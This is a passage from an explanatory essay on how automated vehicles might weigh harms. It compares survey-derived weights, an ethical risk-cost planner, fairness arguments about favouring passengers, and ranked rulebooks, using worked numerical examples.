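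The options varied in six attributes, each with four levels. Five came from the earlier list, and the sixth was environmental harm. Gros and colleagues left out perceived vulnerability, although it had scored higher in the rating study than three of the attributes they kept.

They also never asked participants to choose between a slight harm and a serious one. In the 12 critical questions, both options led to severe injury or death, and in the other 18, both led to minor injury or no physical harm. The researchers reasoned that if a question had paired a slight harm with a serious one, participants would simply have avoided the serious harm, and their answers would have revealed nothing about the other attributes.

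The resulting goal function has two stages. If only one of the two actions leads to severe injury or death, the car chooses the other, regardless of any other factor. If both fall into the same harm group, the car adds up the weights for that group and chooses the action with the higher total. The first-stage rule rests on a pilot study of ten people, since no question in the main experiment could test it.

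The weights come from a multinomial logit model, a standard tool for analysing choices. It gives each option a utility, *U*, which is the sum of the weights of its levels, and turns utilities into probabilities:

*P*(A) = *e*^*U*(A) / (*e*^*U*(A) + *e*^*U*(B) + *e*^*U*(neither))

Only differences in utility matter. If nobody chooses "neither", two equal options each attract half the participants. An option that is one point ahead attracts 73 per cent, and one that is two points ahead attracts 88 per cent. A computer searches for the weights that make the participants' actual answers as probable as possible. For critical questions, the search produced these:

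| Attribute | Weights of its levels |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | severe injury +0.45; death −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | moderate distress −0.99; severe trauma −1.54 |
| Victim's responsibility | full 0; partial −1.40; none −1.89; pushed into danger −1.47 |
| Victim's age (fair innings) | over 80: 0; 50 to 70: −0.33; 20 to 49: −1.77; child −1.30 |
| Legality of the car's action | legal 0; minor infraction −1.71; moderate −1.24; severe −1.87 |
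| Environmental harm | minimal 0; low +0.49; moderate −0.41; high −0.60 |

The plus sign for severe injury means that participants preferred it to death, the only alternative in these questions.

### How far to trust the weights

Gros and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to four-fifths of the answers and predicting the rest, and did this five times. It correctly predicted an average of 63.8 per cent of the choices between the two actions, with a range of 57.5 to 66.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the answers followed a pattern, but the model's success was modest. Each fifth held 417 or 418 answers. Neither number is a multiple of 24, so the researchers must have divided up answers rather than people. The model was therefore largely predicting choices by participants, and on questions, that were already in the data used to fit it.

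They also report a measure of fit (McFadden's rho-squared) of 0.43 for critical questions and 0.46 for the others, which they call strong. This measure compares their model with one that treats all three responses as equally likely, although participants chose "neither" only 3.4 per cent of the time. A model that included only this fact, and nothing about ethics, would score about 0.25.

No single formula could have predicted everyone's answers, because participants disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.29, where 1 means everyone gives the same answer and 0 means agreement is no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. With this much disagreement, a formula that always picked the majority's option would match roughly three in four answers at best. Gros and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real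 differences in values rather than careless answers, and the low number of opt-outs supports this explanation. A car using the formula would therefore regularly act against the wishes of a large minority, even among students at one university.

The individual weights are less reliable than the overall pattern. The twelve critical questions provide only twelve comparisons between two actions, and the model estimated 23 numbers from them. Distinguishing those numbers depended heavily on the few occasions when someone chose neither action. Many of the estimates were so closely correlated that the researchers cut each model to about 14 weights before testing its predictions. The 63.8 per cent figure comes from the shorter version, while the table gives the weights of the full one.

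Some of those weights are odd. A brief crossing into a bus lane counts more than speeding through a residential area, and harm to a 30-year-old counts more than harm to a child. The margins of error are wide enough that both results could be due to chance in a small sample.

### Two cases worked through

A calculation shows how a car would choose between two actions that both cause severe trauma and minimal environmental harm if it applied such numbers directly. The example is not from Gros and colleagues, but it uses their published weights for critical cases. It leaves out the constants, which mainly reflect people's reluctance to choose neither option.

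In Option A, the car kills a 60-year-old who is fully responsible for the danger, and the car breaks no law. The option's score is −0.70 − 1.54 − 0.33 = −2.57.

In Option B, a blameless 30-year-old is severely injured and the car commits a minor infraction. Its score is 0.45 − 1.54 − 1.89 − 1.77 − 1.71 = −6.46.

The car would choose the option that results in death. The 3.89-point gap corresponds to a prediction that 98 per cent of participants would do the same. The first stage of the function doesn't prevent this, because death and severe injury belong to the same harm group. If the 30-year-old had suffered only a small fracture, the car would have chosen option B immediately, no matter how many laws it had to break.

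Some people would defend this result. Participants described a trade-off in which they would let someone over 80 die rather than leave a child with lifelong post-traumatic stress. But the same weights also give a result that is much harder to defend. Suppose both actions hit the same person and cause the same trauma. The car can stay within the law and kill that person, or it can cross briefly into a bus lane and leave them with a disability. Apart from the terms the two actions share, the death scores −0.70 and the injury scores 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26, so the car again chooses the death.

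The participants are unlikely to have wanted this. All of them said that physical harm should always count, and 21 per cent said that legality never should. The formula produces this result because it gives a minor infraction the same 1.71-point penalty whether or not the infraction saves a life. People probably don't think that way, and Gros and colleagues say that they have yet to study how attributes interact. The lead of 0.56 points is also small relative to the uncertainty in the infraction weight, which has a standard error of 0.38. A researcher reading the table would see that uncertainty, but a planner that only compares the two totals would not account for it.

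Putting death in its own harm group would correct both cases. The car would then always choose a severe injury over a death, regardless of the victim's age or responsibility. That may well be a better rule, but the choice data can't support it. Participants answered questions about pairs of outcomes, and nobody asked them to approve the formula.

### Taking the formula back to the public

The Dutch group proposes asking the public again as part of a Socio-Technological Feedback Loop, which repeatedly revises the goal function through four kinds of work. Designers turn public preferences into rules for the car, developers build and test the system, and operators observe how it behaves in use. Those responsible for governance check the rules against the law and changing expectations. Each group's findings can lead the others to revise their work.

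Next, participants would watch simulations of the car's decisions and learn which attributes determined them. If people kept objecting, the researchers would change the weights, let attributes interact or add new ones. This test should catch the bus-lane case quickly. It would also answer a fair objection to the choice experiment, because people would be judging the policy as well as the cases it came from.

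The researchers had proposed this loop but not run it when they published the study. Their results on environmental harm suggest that the loop won't always settle disagreements. Participants in the rating study asked for environmental harm to be included as an attribute, and the researchers added it. In the choice experiment, 9 per cent of participants said that a car should always consider it and 23 per cent said that it never should. More rounds of feedback can reveal such a dispute, but someone still has to decide it, and the methods for combining conflicting answers have their own problems.

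A larger gap separates the formula from what a fleet does all day. The formula has no term for the number of people harmed, whether they are inside or outside the car, or time. Participants in the rating study gave arrival time low scores because they thought safety should always come first. Gros and colleagues replied that a car has to get people somewhere in reasonable time, or they might as well walk, so arrival time should be traded off against safety. The choice experiment then left arrival time out, so the formula can't determine how fast a car should drive past a school or how long it should wait behind a cyclist.

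It also contains no probabilities. If even a tiny chance of death makes a situation critical, almost every manoeuvre is critical. Setting a minimum probability would avoid this, but the first stage would then leave out the small risks behind the statistical trolley problem. Gros and colleagues accept that a car would need thresholds for the probability and severity of harm, and that mistakes near those thresholds could make its decisions inconsistent.

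The choice method could handle these questions. Researchers could ask people to choose between a fleet that waits four seconds longer behind each cyclist and one that passes closer, telling them how many injuries a year to expect from each across a city. By varying the delay, the number of injuries and who suffers them, researchers could estimate weights in units that a planner can use. Because these questions are less entertaining than runaway-car dilemmas, researchers would probably have to pay participants, as the Dutch group did in its first study.

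## The view that risk should be shared by fixed principles

A survey can measure exactly what people want and still lead to an unjust policy. In a city where nine people in ten drive and one cycles, sincere answers could produce a policy that moves risk from drivers to cyclists. The Moral Machine's visitors showed a related bias, since those in more unequal countries treated executives and homeless people more unequally. Some ethicists and engineers conclude that public bodies, with expert advice, should set principles for sharing risk that hold whatever the majority prefers. Authorities already do something similar when they set speed limits, accepting some injuries in return for faster journeys.

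Principles about risk also suit a computer, because applying them requires estimates of how likely and how severe each possible collision is. A car can make these estimates for every manoeuvre, including ordinary ones such as passing a cyclist.

In 2020 an expert group of the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, covering road safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) reports that the group treated dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and called for shared ethical principles to guide it. The group also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected about as well as other road users. Such recommendations don't specify the numbers in a cost function, so the three researchers, all at the Technical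 University of Munich, built a planner that computes them. They believed it was the first ethical planner to follow the group's recommendations and work in traffic generally, and they published its code.

### From a path to a risk

The planner samples many candidate paths and estimates the risk each would impose on every road user nearby. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity, calculates a cost for each path in the highest level available, and follows the path with the lowest cost. It then repeats the process from the car's new position.

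Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm the collision would do. For the probability, a neural network predicts where each road user will go, as a spread of possible positions around the likeliest path, and the planner calculates the chance that the car will occupy the same space. For the harm, the planner first works out how abruptly a crash would change a person's speed:

Δ*v* = *M* / (*m* + *M*) × √(*v*² + *u*² − 2*vu* cos α)

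Here *m* and *v* are the mass and speed of the person's own vehicle (or of the person, if on foot), *M* and *u* are those of the other party, and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the crash changes the cyclist's speed by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

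A second formula turns this change of speed into a harm score between 0 and 1:

*H* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *k*))

The constant *k* depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for people on foot or bicycles. The score is based on the probability that someone suffers an injury of grade 3 or above on a medical scale that runs to 6.

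The model leaves out age, gender and quality of life, as ethics committees had asked, and its designers did not want to decide whether death is worse than lifelong disability. But the planner still treats serious injury and death almost alike, because a crash that is certain to cause either one scores close to 1. The Dutch students' formula had the same weakness because it put death and severe injury in one harm group.

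The planner also needs a single risk figure per person for each path, although the danger changes from moment to moment. It uses the highest value along the path. It can't add up the risks from each moment, because the chance of hitting a cyclist now and the chance of hitting the same cyclist half a second later are not independent. So a car that stays close to a cyclist for three seconds may score no worse than a car that is equally close for one second.

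### A ceiling on risk

Before comparing costs, the planner removes paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. In the researchers' example, a car is behind a cyclist, and overtaking would exceed the limit. Staying behind would not, so the car stays there, however long the queue. If every available path exceeds the limit, the planner selects one based on risk alone, without considering comfort or travel time.

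A legislature could debate the ceiling more easily than any other part of this planner, because it is one number that applies to every manoeuvre. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value, but they suggest today's safety level with human drivers as a first indication, and they expect the public to demand much greater safety from a machine.

A ceiling on the risk of each manoeuvre doesn't limit the total harm over a year. Suppose the ceiling is a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury. If the hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars reached that ceiling on each of its 22 million passes a year, it would seriously injure about 22 cyclists annually. With 20,000 cars the figure would be nearly 150, even though every pass was within the ceiling. To limit the total, a regulator would have to lower the ceiling as the fleet grew or set a second limit for the whole fleet.

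### The four terms

For each valid path, the planner adds up costs for risk, comfort and travel time. The risk cost has four parts. In the formulas, *R*ᵢ is the risk to road user *i*, *H*ᵢ is the harm that person would suffer in a collision, and *n* is the number of road users.

- The Bayes term is the average risk, *B* = Σ*R*ᵢ / *n*. It comes from utilitarianism, and on its own it would make the car choose the path with the lowest total risk, whoever bears it.
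- The equality term is the average difference in risk between two road users, *E* = Σ|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2], with each pair counted once. It is zero when everyone bears the same risk.
- The maximin term is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, *M* = (max *H*ᵢ)^γ. It borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how the worst-off fare. It ignores how likely the harm is, and the exponent γ, which must be at least 1, reduces the term to make up for that.
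- The responsibility term is *S* = Σ*r*ᵢ*R*ᵢ / *n*, where *r*ᵢ runs from 0 to just under 1 and rises with a person's responsibility for the danger.

The planner weighs the terms and combines them:

*J* = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*S*

The responsibility term has a minus sign and the same weight as the Bayes term, so it partly cancels a responsible person's share of the average. With *r* = 0.5, the average counts half of that person's risk. The researchers rule out *r* = 1, because the Bayes term would then take no account of the person at all. (The preprint omits the division by *n* from this term. Taken literally, its formula would reward a car among three road users for endangering anyone whose *r* was above one third, which is the opposite of what its text intends.)

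Responsibility can arise in three ways. The planner computes the area that each road user could physically and legally reach, and a collision outside that area counts against the person who left it. Drivers always carry a little responsibility because their vehicles bring mass and speed into traffic. A driver who could have avoided a crash, as the one behind usually can in a rear-end collision, carries more. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the responsibility term will discourage people from stepping out in front of automated vehicles, counting on them to stop. They also concede, citing the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for his life, and a car's sensors can't tell the two apart.

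Dividing by *n* makes scenes of different sizes comparable, but it also gives each person's risk less weight as the planner detects more road users. A cyclist at a risk of 4 in 100,000 adds 1.33 in 100,000 to the Bayes term if the planner has detected three road users and 0.13 in 100,000 if it has detected 30. The penalty for waiting behind the cyclist stays the same, so on a crowded street the car gives up less time to reduce any one person's risk.

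### Three manoeuvres, three answers

Suppose a car is catching up with a cyclist while another driver is in the next lane. The car can pass close to the cyclist, pass further out, or brake hard. The risks are invented to describe a difficult situation and are given in units of 1 in 100,000.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Other driver | Passenger | Bayes | Equality | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
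| Pass close | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0.8 |
| Pass further out | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Brake hard | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0.2 |

If only the Bayes term counts, the car passes close, because this gives the lowest total risk even though the cyclist bears four-fifths of it. If only equality counts, the car passes further out, and if only maximin counts, it brakes. Braking puts the passenger at a high risk of a mild collision. With a harm of at most 0.2, a risk of 4 in 100,000 means a crash at least once in 5,000 such moments. That frequency doesn't affect the maximin choice, which depends only on how bad the worst crash would be.

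Giving the three terms equal weights is not neutral, because γ determines how much the maximin term counts. With γ = 1, the maximin term is 0.8 or 0.2 and the other terms are a few hundred-thousandths, so maximin alone determines the choice and the car brakes. With γ = 50, 0.8 shrinks to about 1.4 hundred-thousandths and 0.2 to almost zero. The totals, in hundred-thousandths, are then 5.4 for passing close, 3.4 for passing further out and 4.3 for braking, so the car passes further out. If the engineer keeps γ at 50 and gives the Bayes term eight times the weight of each of the others, the car passes close.

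A finding of responsibility can also shift the balance. If the cyclist has just run a red light and the planner sets *r* at 0.5, the Bayes scores for the two passes fall to 1.00 and 1.67. To justify the close pass, the weight on Bayes must then be three and a half times the weight on equality, down from more than seven times.

The equality term can also make things worse for some people without helping anyone. Suppose the car's only options are to pass close or to make a different manoeuvre that exposes all three people to a risk of 4, with the same greatest harm of 0.8. If Bayes and equality have the same weight, the two options tie. With slightly more weight on equality, the car would choose the second, which multiplies the risk to the driver and the passenger by eight and doesn't change the cyclist's. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, and it applies to any rule that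 values equality for its own sake.

The moral decision therefore depends on the weights, which the principles do not supply. Geisslinger and colleagues accept this. They leave the weights open, say that a consensus among all road users should determine them, and propose user studies as the next step. They also allow that different countries, cultures or even individuals may want different settings. The public would then set the most important numbers, even though the principles were supposed to restrain its preferences. Individual settings would be especially awkward because, as the researchers warn, passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them at all costs.

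### Should a car favour its passengers?

A philosopher could reply that good arguments can narrow the range of acceptable weights even if they can't fix each one. For example, Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that companies should not sell cars that put their own occupants first, even though most US respondents in a 2016 survey he cites would have preferred to buy one.

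In one of his cases, a small car with two people inside has swerved to avoid an animal and stopped across a country road. A driverless SUV cannot stop in time. If it goes straight on, it will almost certainly kill the small car's passenger. If it steers into a concrete wall, its occupant has a 30 per cent chance of serious injury and a 2 per cent chance of death. If it crosses the road to the far shoulder, its occupant will most likely be unhurt, but an oncoming truck will probably swerve to avoid the SUV. The truck has a 70 per cent chance of hitting the small car and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of killing both people.

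Crossing the road therefore causes about 1.3 deaths on average, and hitting the wall causes 0.02. A car that puts its occupant first will cross. It will probably drive away undamaged, and the police will record a collision between a truck and a small car. Berkey notes that driverless cars could cause serious harm in this way without, strictly speaking, being in an accident.

Berkey's principle is that the risks of the road should fall equally on everyone whom motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason to depart from this. Reducing total harm is such a reason, and it takes priority when the two aims conflict. His view therefore avoids the levelling-down objection, but it ranks the aims instead of weighing them. He sees little conflict in practice, because he assesses fairness before anyone knows which situations they will meet. A driver who loses from a harm-minimising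 policy in one situation may gain from it in another. The Munich planner's equality term compares risks within a single manoeuvre, so it doesn't count gains in later situations.

This reasoning works for drivers, who continually change places, but much less well for cyclists. Someone who cycles everywhere is on the same side of the trade-off every day. Berkey suggests a different reason to protect cyclists and pedestrians. They expose others to little or no risk, while people who ride in cars create serious risk for their own benefit and should bear more of it. It may therefore be wrong to swerve into one pedestrian even to save several occupants from very serious harm. The two halves of his view conflict when applied to the three manoeuvres. Minimising harm favours the close pass, with a total risk of 5 against 6, but passing further out would halve the risk to the person who endangers others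 least. He doesn't say how much extra total risk that reduction would justify.

Most of his case against favouring occupants over other drivers rests on wealth. If driverless cars are expensive at first, cars that protect their occupants will move risk from richer people onto poorer ones. Berkey considers two main objections:

- Carmakers already sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants and endanger people in smaller cars, and few people think this wrong. Berkey replies that it is troubling too, and that people overlook it because making a product safer for its buyer usually harms nobody else.
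- Even selfish driverless cars might make everyone safer than today. Berkey agrees that an unequal improvement would be better than none. But he doubts that this is the choice, since buyers who learned how safe the cars were might accept fair programming.

The wealth argument is also weaker for a taxi fleet with low fares. Berkey accepts that if driverless travel cost no more than driving, its users could fairly claim some priority over people who chose to go on driving, because the users would have chosen the safer option. The fleet's operator could therefore use his reasoning to favour its passengers over drivers, but not over cyclists or pedestrians, who impose even less risk than the passengers do.

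He also limits the duty to the company that would be first to break the rule. Once one company sells cars that favour their occupants, he thinks it is probably permissible for others to do the same. A duty that lapses as soon as one company breaks it won't last long in a competitive market, which is a strong reason for a public body to impose the rule on everyone.

### Claims of different strength

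Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) are more sympathetic to passengers. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, they argue that people see their car as acting on their behalf and reasonably expect some loyalty from it. In their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim on how the car behaves, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury they would suffer. Each road user also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable society finds it to satisfy their claim. A "moral profile" determines how the car weighs its passengers' claims against those of people outside.

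Unlike a Bayes term, which adds claims together, the theory does not let many small claims combine to outweigh one large one. It takes this limit from contractualism, which holds that an objection to a rule must come from the rule's effect on individual people.

In their worked case, the car can hit another vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, followed by the people in the other vehicle and then the car's own passengers. The researchers compare two profiles:

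- "Risk-averse altruism" protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts the passengers at severe risk.
- "Threshold egoism" protects the passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk.

They define severe risk by the change of speed in the crash. The limit is 6.94 metres per second (25 km/h) for a pedestrian and 7.78 (28 km/h) for a frontal collision. At the limit, the chance of a serious injury is typically 10 per cent. For each action, the car calculates an expected harm, which allows for a 20 per cent chance that the manoeuvre goes slightly wrong. For instance, aiming at the pedestrian does the passengers no harm if it goes to plan. But a 10 per cent chance of hitting the other vehicle (harm 8.77) and a 10 per cent chance of hitting the wall (15.80) give an expected harm of 2.46.

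At 54 km/h all three collisions are severe, so the altruistic car falls back on protecting its passengers. Their expected harm is 7.02 if it aims at the other vehicle, 12.64 at the wall and 2.46 at the pedestrian, so it hits the pedestrian. The egoistic car hits the wall. At 27 km/h the wall is no longer a severe risk to the passengers, and the altruistic car now hits the wall while the egoistic car hits the pedestrian.

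The fixed limits can lead an altruistic car to run over a young pedestrian at high speed to protect its passengers, which few people who chose such a car would expect. Under the altruistic profile, hitting a wall at just under 28 km/h is the right choice and hitting it at just over that speed is forbidden, although nobody could feel the difference between the two crashes. The Munich planner's weighted terms change gradually with speed, which avoids such jumps except at the ceiling.

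Using valence also requires deciding which personal features may count. The example ranks people partly by age, which Germany's ethics code forbids. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that ranks based on types of road user, such as pedestrian or cyclist, might satisfy the code. Seemingly harmless features can also cause problems. In an example they take from Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet does less damage, but a policy of doing so punishes people for wearing helmets. The Munich planner could have a similar effect, since its Bayes term favours steering risk towards whoever is better protected.

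In a footnote, Evans and colleagues describe the work as a "what if" study that could help regulators explore such policies, and they don't prescribe either profile. The theory applies only when every available action would endanger a life or break a traffic rule. It leaves ordinary driving, including the statistical trolley problem, to a standard planner.

*Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2022, *Decision Analysis*) leaves still more of the moral choice to the user. Its framework provides a general tree of objectives for an automated vehicle, suggests attributes for measuring them, and uses multi-attribute utility functions to combine measurements on several scales into a single score. Governments, manufacturers and passengers can adapt each part to their own ethical outlook and try out the trade-offs in simulation.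 A regulator could use the framework to see what a policy would do before requiring it, and a manufacturer could use it to openly specify a car that puts its passengers first.

### Do the principles change how a car drives?

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner on 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of benchmark problems for motion planning. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. The researchers compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a "standard" one, which ignored risk. They weighted the principles equally and left out responsibility, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

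Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered these values for every group compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put pedestrians and cyclists at much less.

In the crashes that occurred in the simulations, however, the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to unavoidable errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes, and both explanations are plausible. Still, the main benefit for pedestrians and cyclists has so far appeared only in the planner's own risk estimates, not in injuries.

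Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the same Bayes, equality and maximin terms to train a planner by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones earn the most reward. They rewarded progress and steady speed, and required the software to keep its accumulated risk below a limit. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so their method replays the most informative ones more often during training. They trained the planner on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 75 others. A selfish version counted only the risk to its own car, and a standard version, trained by a simpler method, had no risk term.

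| Version | Cost limit | Risk to others | Risk to own car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

At the strictest limit, the ethical version cut the risk to others by 82 per cent compared with the standard one, and the selfish version cut it by 75 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from avoiding collisions in general, whoever they would hurt. This supports the engineers who think most of the benefit comes from careful driving. The risk to others was 0.099 with the selfish version and 0.071 with the ethical one, a small difference given that each result has a spread of about 0.07.

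Li and Okhrin emphasise that the ethical car was also safer for its own occupants than the selfish one. This was true at the two stricter limits, but at the loosest the selfish car had the lower risk, 0.025 against 0.031. If larger tests confirm the ethical car's advantage, they would remove much of the commercial case for favouring passengers.

How well the formula works also depends on the learning method. When the researchers removed the part of the network that stores information about recent traffic, the ethical version at the strictest limit put others at more risk than the selfish version did (0.213 against 0.158). A company could therefore train a car on agreed principles and get worse behaviour than if it had ignored other people's safety, and it would have to measure the result to find out.

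In one test scenario, the full ethical version stayed behind a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the other versions moved out to pass. It could do this partly because the researchers estimated risk using the paths that pedestrians and cyclists went on to follow in the recordings, with some random error added. A car on a real street has to predict those paths, and Li and Okhrin name prediction as the next thing to add.

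Their ethical cost treats all road users alike, but the ordinary driving reward deducts 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting another vehicle. It also deducts 15 for leaving the road, so that part of the scoring penalizes driving onto an empty verge as heavily as hitting a pedestrian.

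## The view that rules and reasons should be ranked, not weighed

In any weighted sum, enough small faults can outweigh a grave one. The Dutch students' weights made a car kill someone rather than cross briefly into a bus lane. An engineer can correct those two weights, but another pair may cause a similar error in a scene nobody has tested. Some engineers therefore prefer to rank values. In a lexical ordering, a lower value counts only when the higher ones are tied, just as dictionaries sort words by their second letter only when the first letters match. A car that ranked life above traffic law would enter the bus lane to avoid killing someone, however many minor offences that involved.

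A ranking is also easier to debate than a set of weights. Most people can say whether a car should stay in its lane or give a parked van more room, but few could say whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.4. The company can later explain what the car did by naming the rule that decided it.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method they used at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company owned by the supplier Aptiv. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, and zero means full compliance. The scoring matters because a car will sometimes have to break a rule. If any speeding scores 1, a car that has to exceed the limit can't lower its score by slowing down again soon, but it can if the score is the number of seconds above the limit. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring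 the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car still brakes when it can't avoid the crash.

A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, though two rules can have equal rank or be left unranked against each other. Path *x* is at least as good as path *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. If every rule ranks above or below every other, the result is a lexical ordering. If they all have equal rank, the result is the familiar weighted formula, according to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026).

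In one of Censi and colleagues' examples, an obstacle partly blocks the lane and the car has four paths:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| B | no | no | yes | second |
| C | no | yes | no | third |
| D | no | yes | no | longest |

The rulebook ranks "don't get blocked" highest and "keep the path short" lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, unranked against each other. Path A is worse than all the others, and C beats D because it is shorter. That leaves B and C, and the rulebook doesn't determine which is better. The car takes B if lane keeping is ranked above clearance, and C if the order is reversed. In planning tests for a Renault Zoe passing a stationary vehicle, nuTonomy's software switched between staying in lane and crossing the line depending on which of these two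 rules ranked higher.

The researchers left such gaps on purpose. They wanted regulators to rank the rules on safety and liability after a public debate, and manufacturers to settle the rest. They prove that a manufacturer can rank the unranked rules, merge rules of equal rank or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any strict preference in the original rulebook. A country could adapt an international rulebook in the same way.

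The company's production software had about 15 rules in 2019. The researchers estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. A dozen groups make 66 pairs, few enough for a public body to debate one at a time. Only the ranking of human safety first seemed settled to the researchers.

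Two kinds of value judgement can still be left out of that debate. Merging rules of equal rank usually means adding them up with weights, and in one nuTonomy test the choice of weight affected where the car changed lanes before a junction. A planner must also pick a single path, so developers have to decide whatever the regulator left open.

A clear ranking can also lead to bad decisions. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. One was driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other was in the opposite lane. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more room to slow down. When the rule against causing a collision outranked the rule against collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit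 the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. That spares a driver who did nothing wrong, but a strict version of this ranking would accept any crash that was someone else's fault, however severe, to avoid a scrape for which the operator was liable.

### Making a planner follow a ranking

The direct way to plan with ranked rules is to find the paths that violate the top rule least, then search among those for the paths that violate the second rule least, and so on. This can take too long for a moving car. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) instead uses a single reward function that always gives a higher-ranked path more reward. For example, if three rules are worth 4, 2 and 1 points, a path that keeps only the top rule earns 4, while a path that keeps only the other two earns 3. The function orders paths of the same rank by the average margin by which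 they satisfy the rules.

Weights can implement a ranking if they are far enough apart. Ranking and weighing differ on whether any amount of a lesser value should outweigh a greater one, and an engineer can write either answer as a formula. Work on the computing problem continued with *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) and *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026).

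### Overtaking a cyclist

Crossing a solid line to avoid a crash is an easy case for a ranking, because avoiding collisions comes first. Crossing it to pass a slow cyclist is harder, because the car can always wait. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, asked 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, about the cyclist case. They started from meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Its "tracking condition" requires an automated system to respond to people's reasons for acting.

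The team at Delft University of Technology first asked what a car should consider when planning any manoeuvre, and sorted the answers into thirteen categories of reasons: safety, rule compliance, fairness, social appropriateness, cultural adaptation, environmental impact, efficiency, comfort, acceptance, interaction with other road users, continuous control, handing control to a driver, and vigilance. Five of the categories are each based on one expert's remarks, and the researchers don't claim that the list is complete.

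The experts then watched a short video accompanied by a description (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025, preprint). In the description, a passenger has an important meeting and will arrive on time in 20 minutes if the car keeps its speed. The car comes up behind a cyclist riding half as fast, on a road where double yellow lines forbid crossing. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

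Only one expert, the only one with a legal background, said outright that the car *should* stay behind. Several said it should overtake, arguing that a car trailing a cyclist for minutes makes the cyclist nervous and frustrates the drivers behind, who may then take risks. Others predicted that the driver would lose patience and take control, which can't happen in a robotaxi because it has no driver.

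Asked to rank three people's aims, 17 of the 18 did so:

| Whose aim | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist (a safe gap) | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Policymaker (the double line, for public safety) | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Passenger (arriving on time) | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Suryana and colleagues conclude that the safety of vulnerable road users comes first, then regulation and the safety of the road system, then secondary values such as comfort and efficiency. All 17 experts put the cyclist above the passenger, so the first place is secure. The second is less secure, because the counts imply that ten experts put the policymaker above the passenger and seven did the reverse. Among the 12 who put the cyclist first, seven ranked the passenger's punctuality above the double line and five ranked it below.

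Suppose a planner applied the Delft order strictly in the following example, in which the risks are invented. The car's target speed is 40 km/h, the cyclist rides at 20 km/h, and the double line continues for two kilometres.

| Option | Risk of injuring the cyclist | Crosses the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow at a distance | 2 in 10 million | no | 3 minutes |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 30 in 10 million | no | none |
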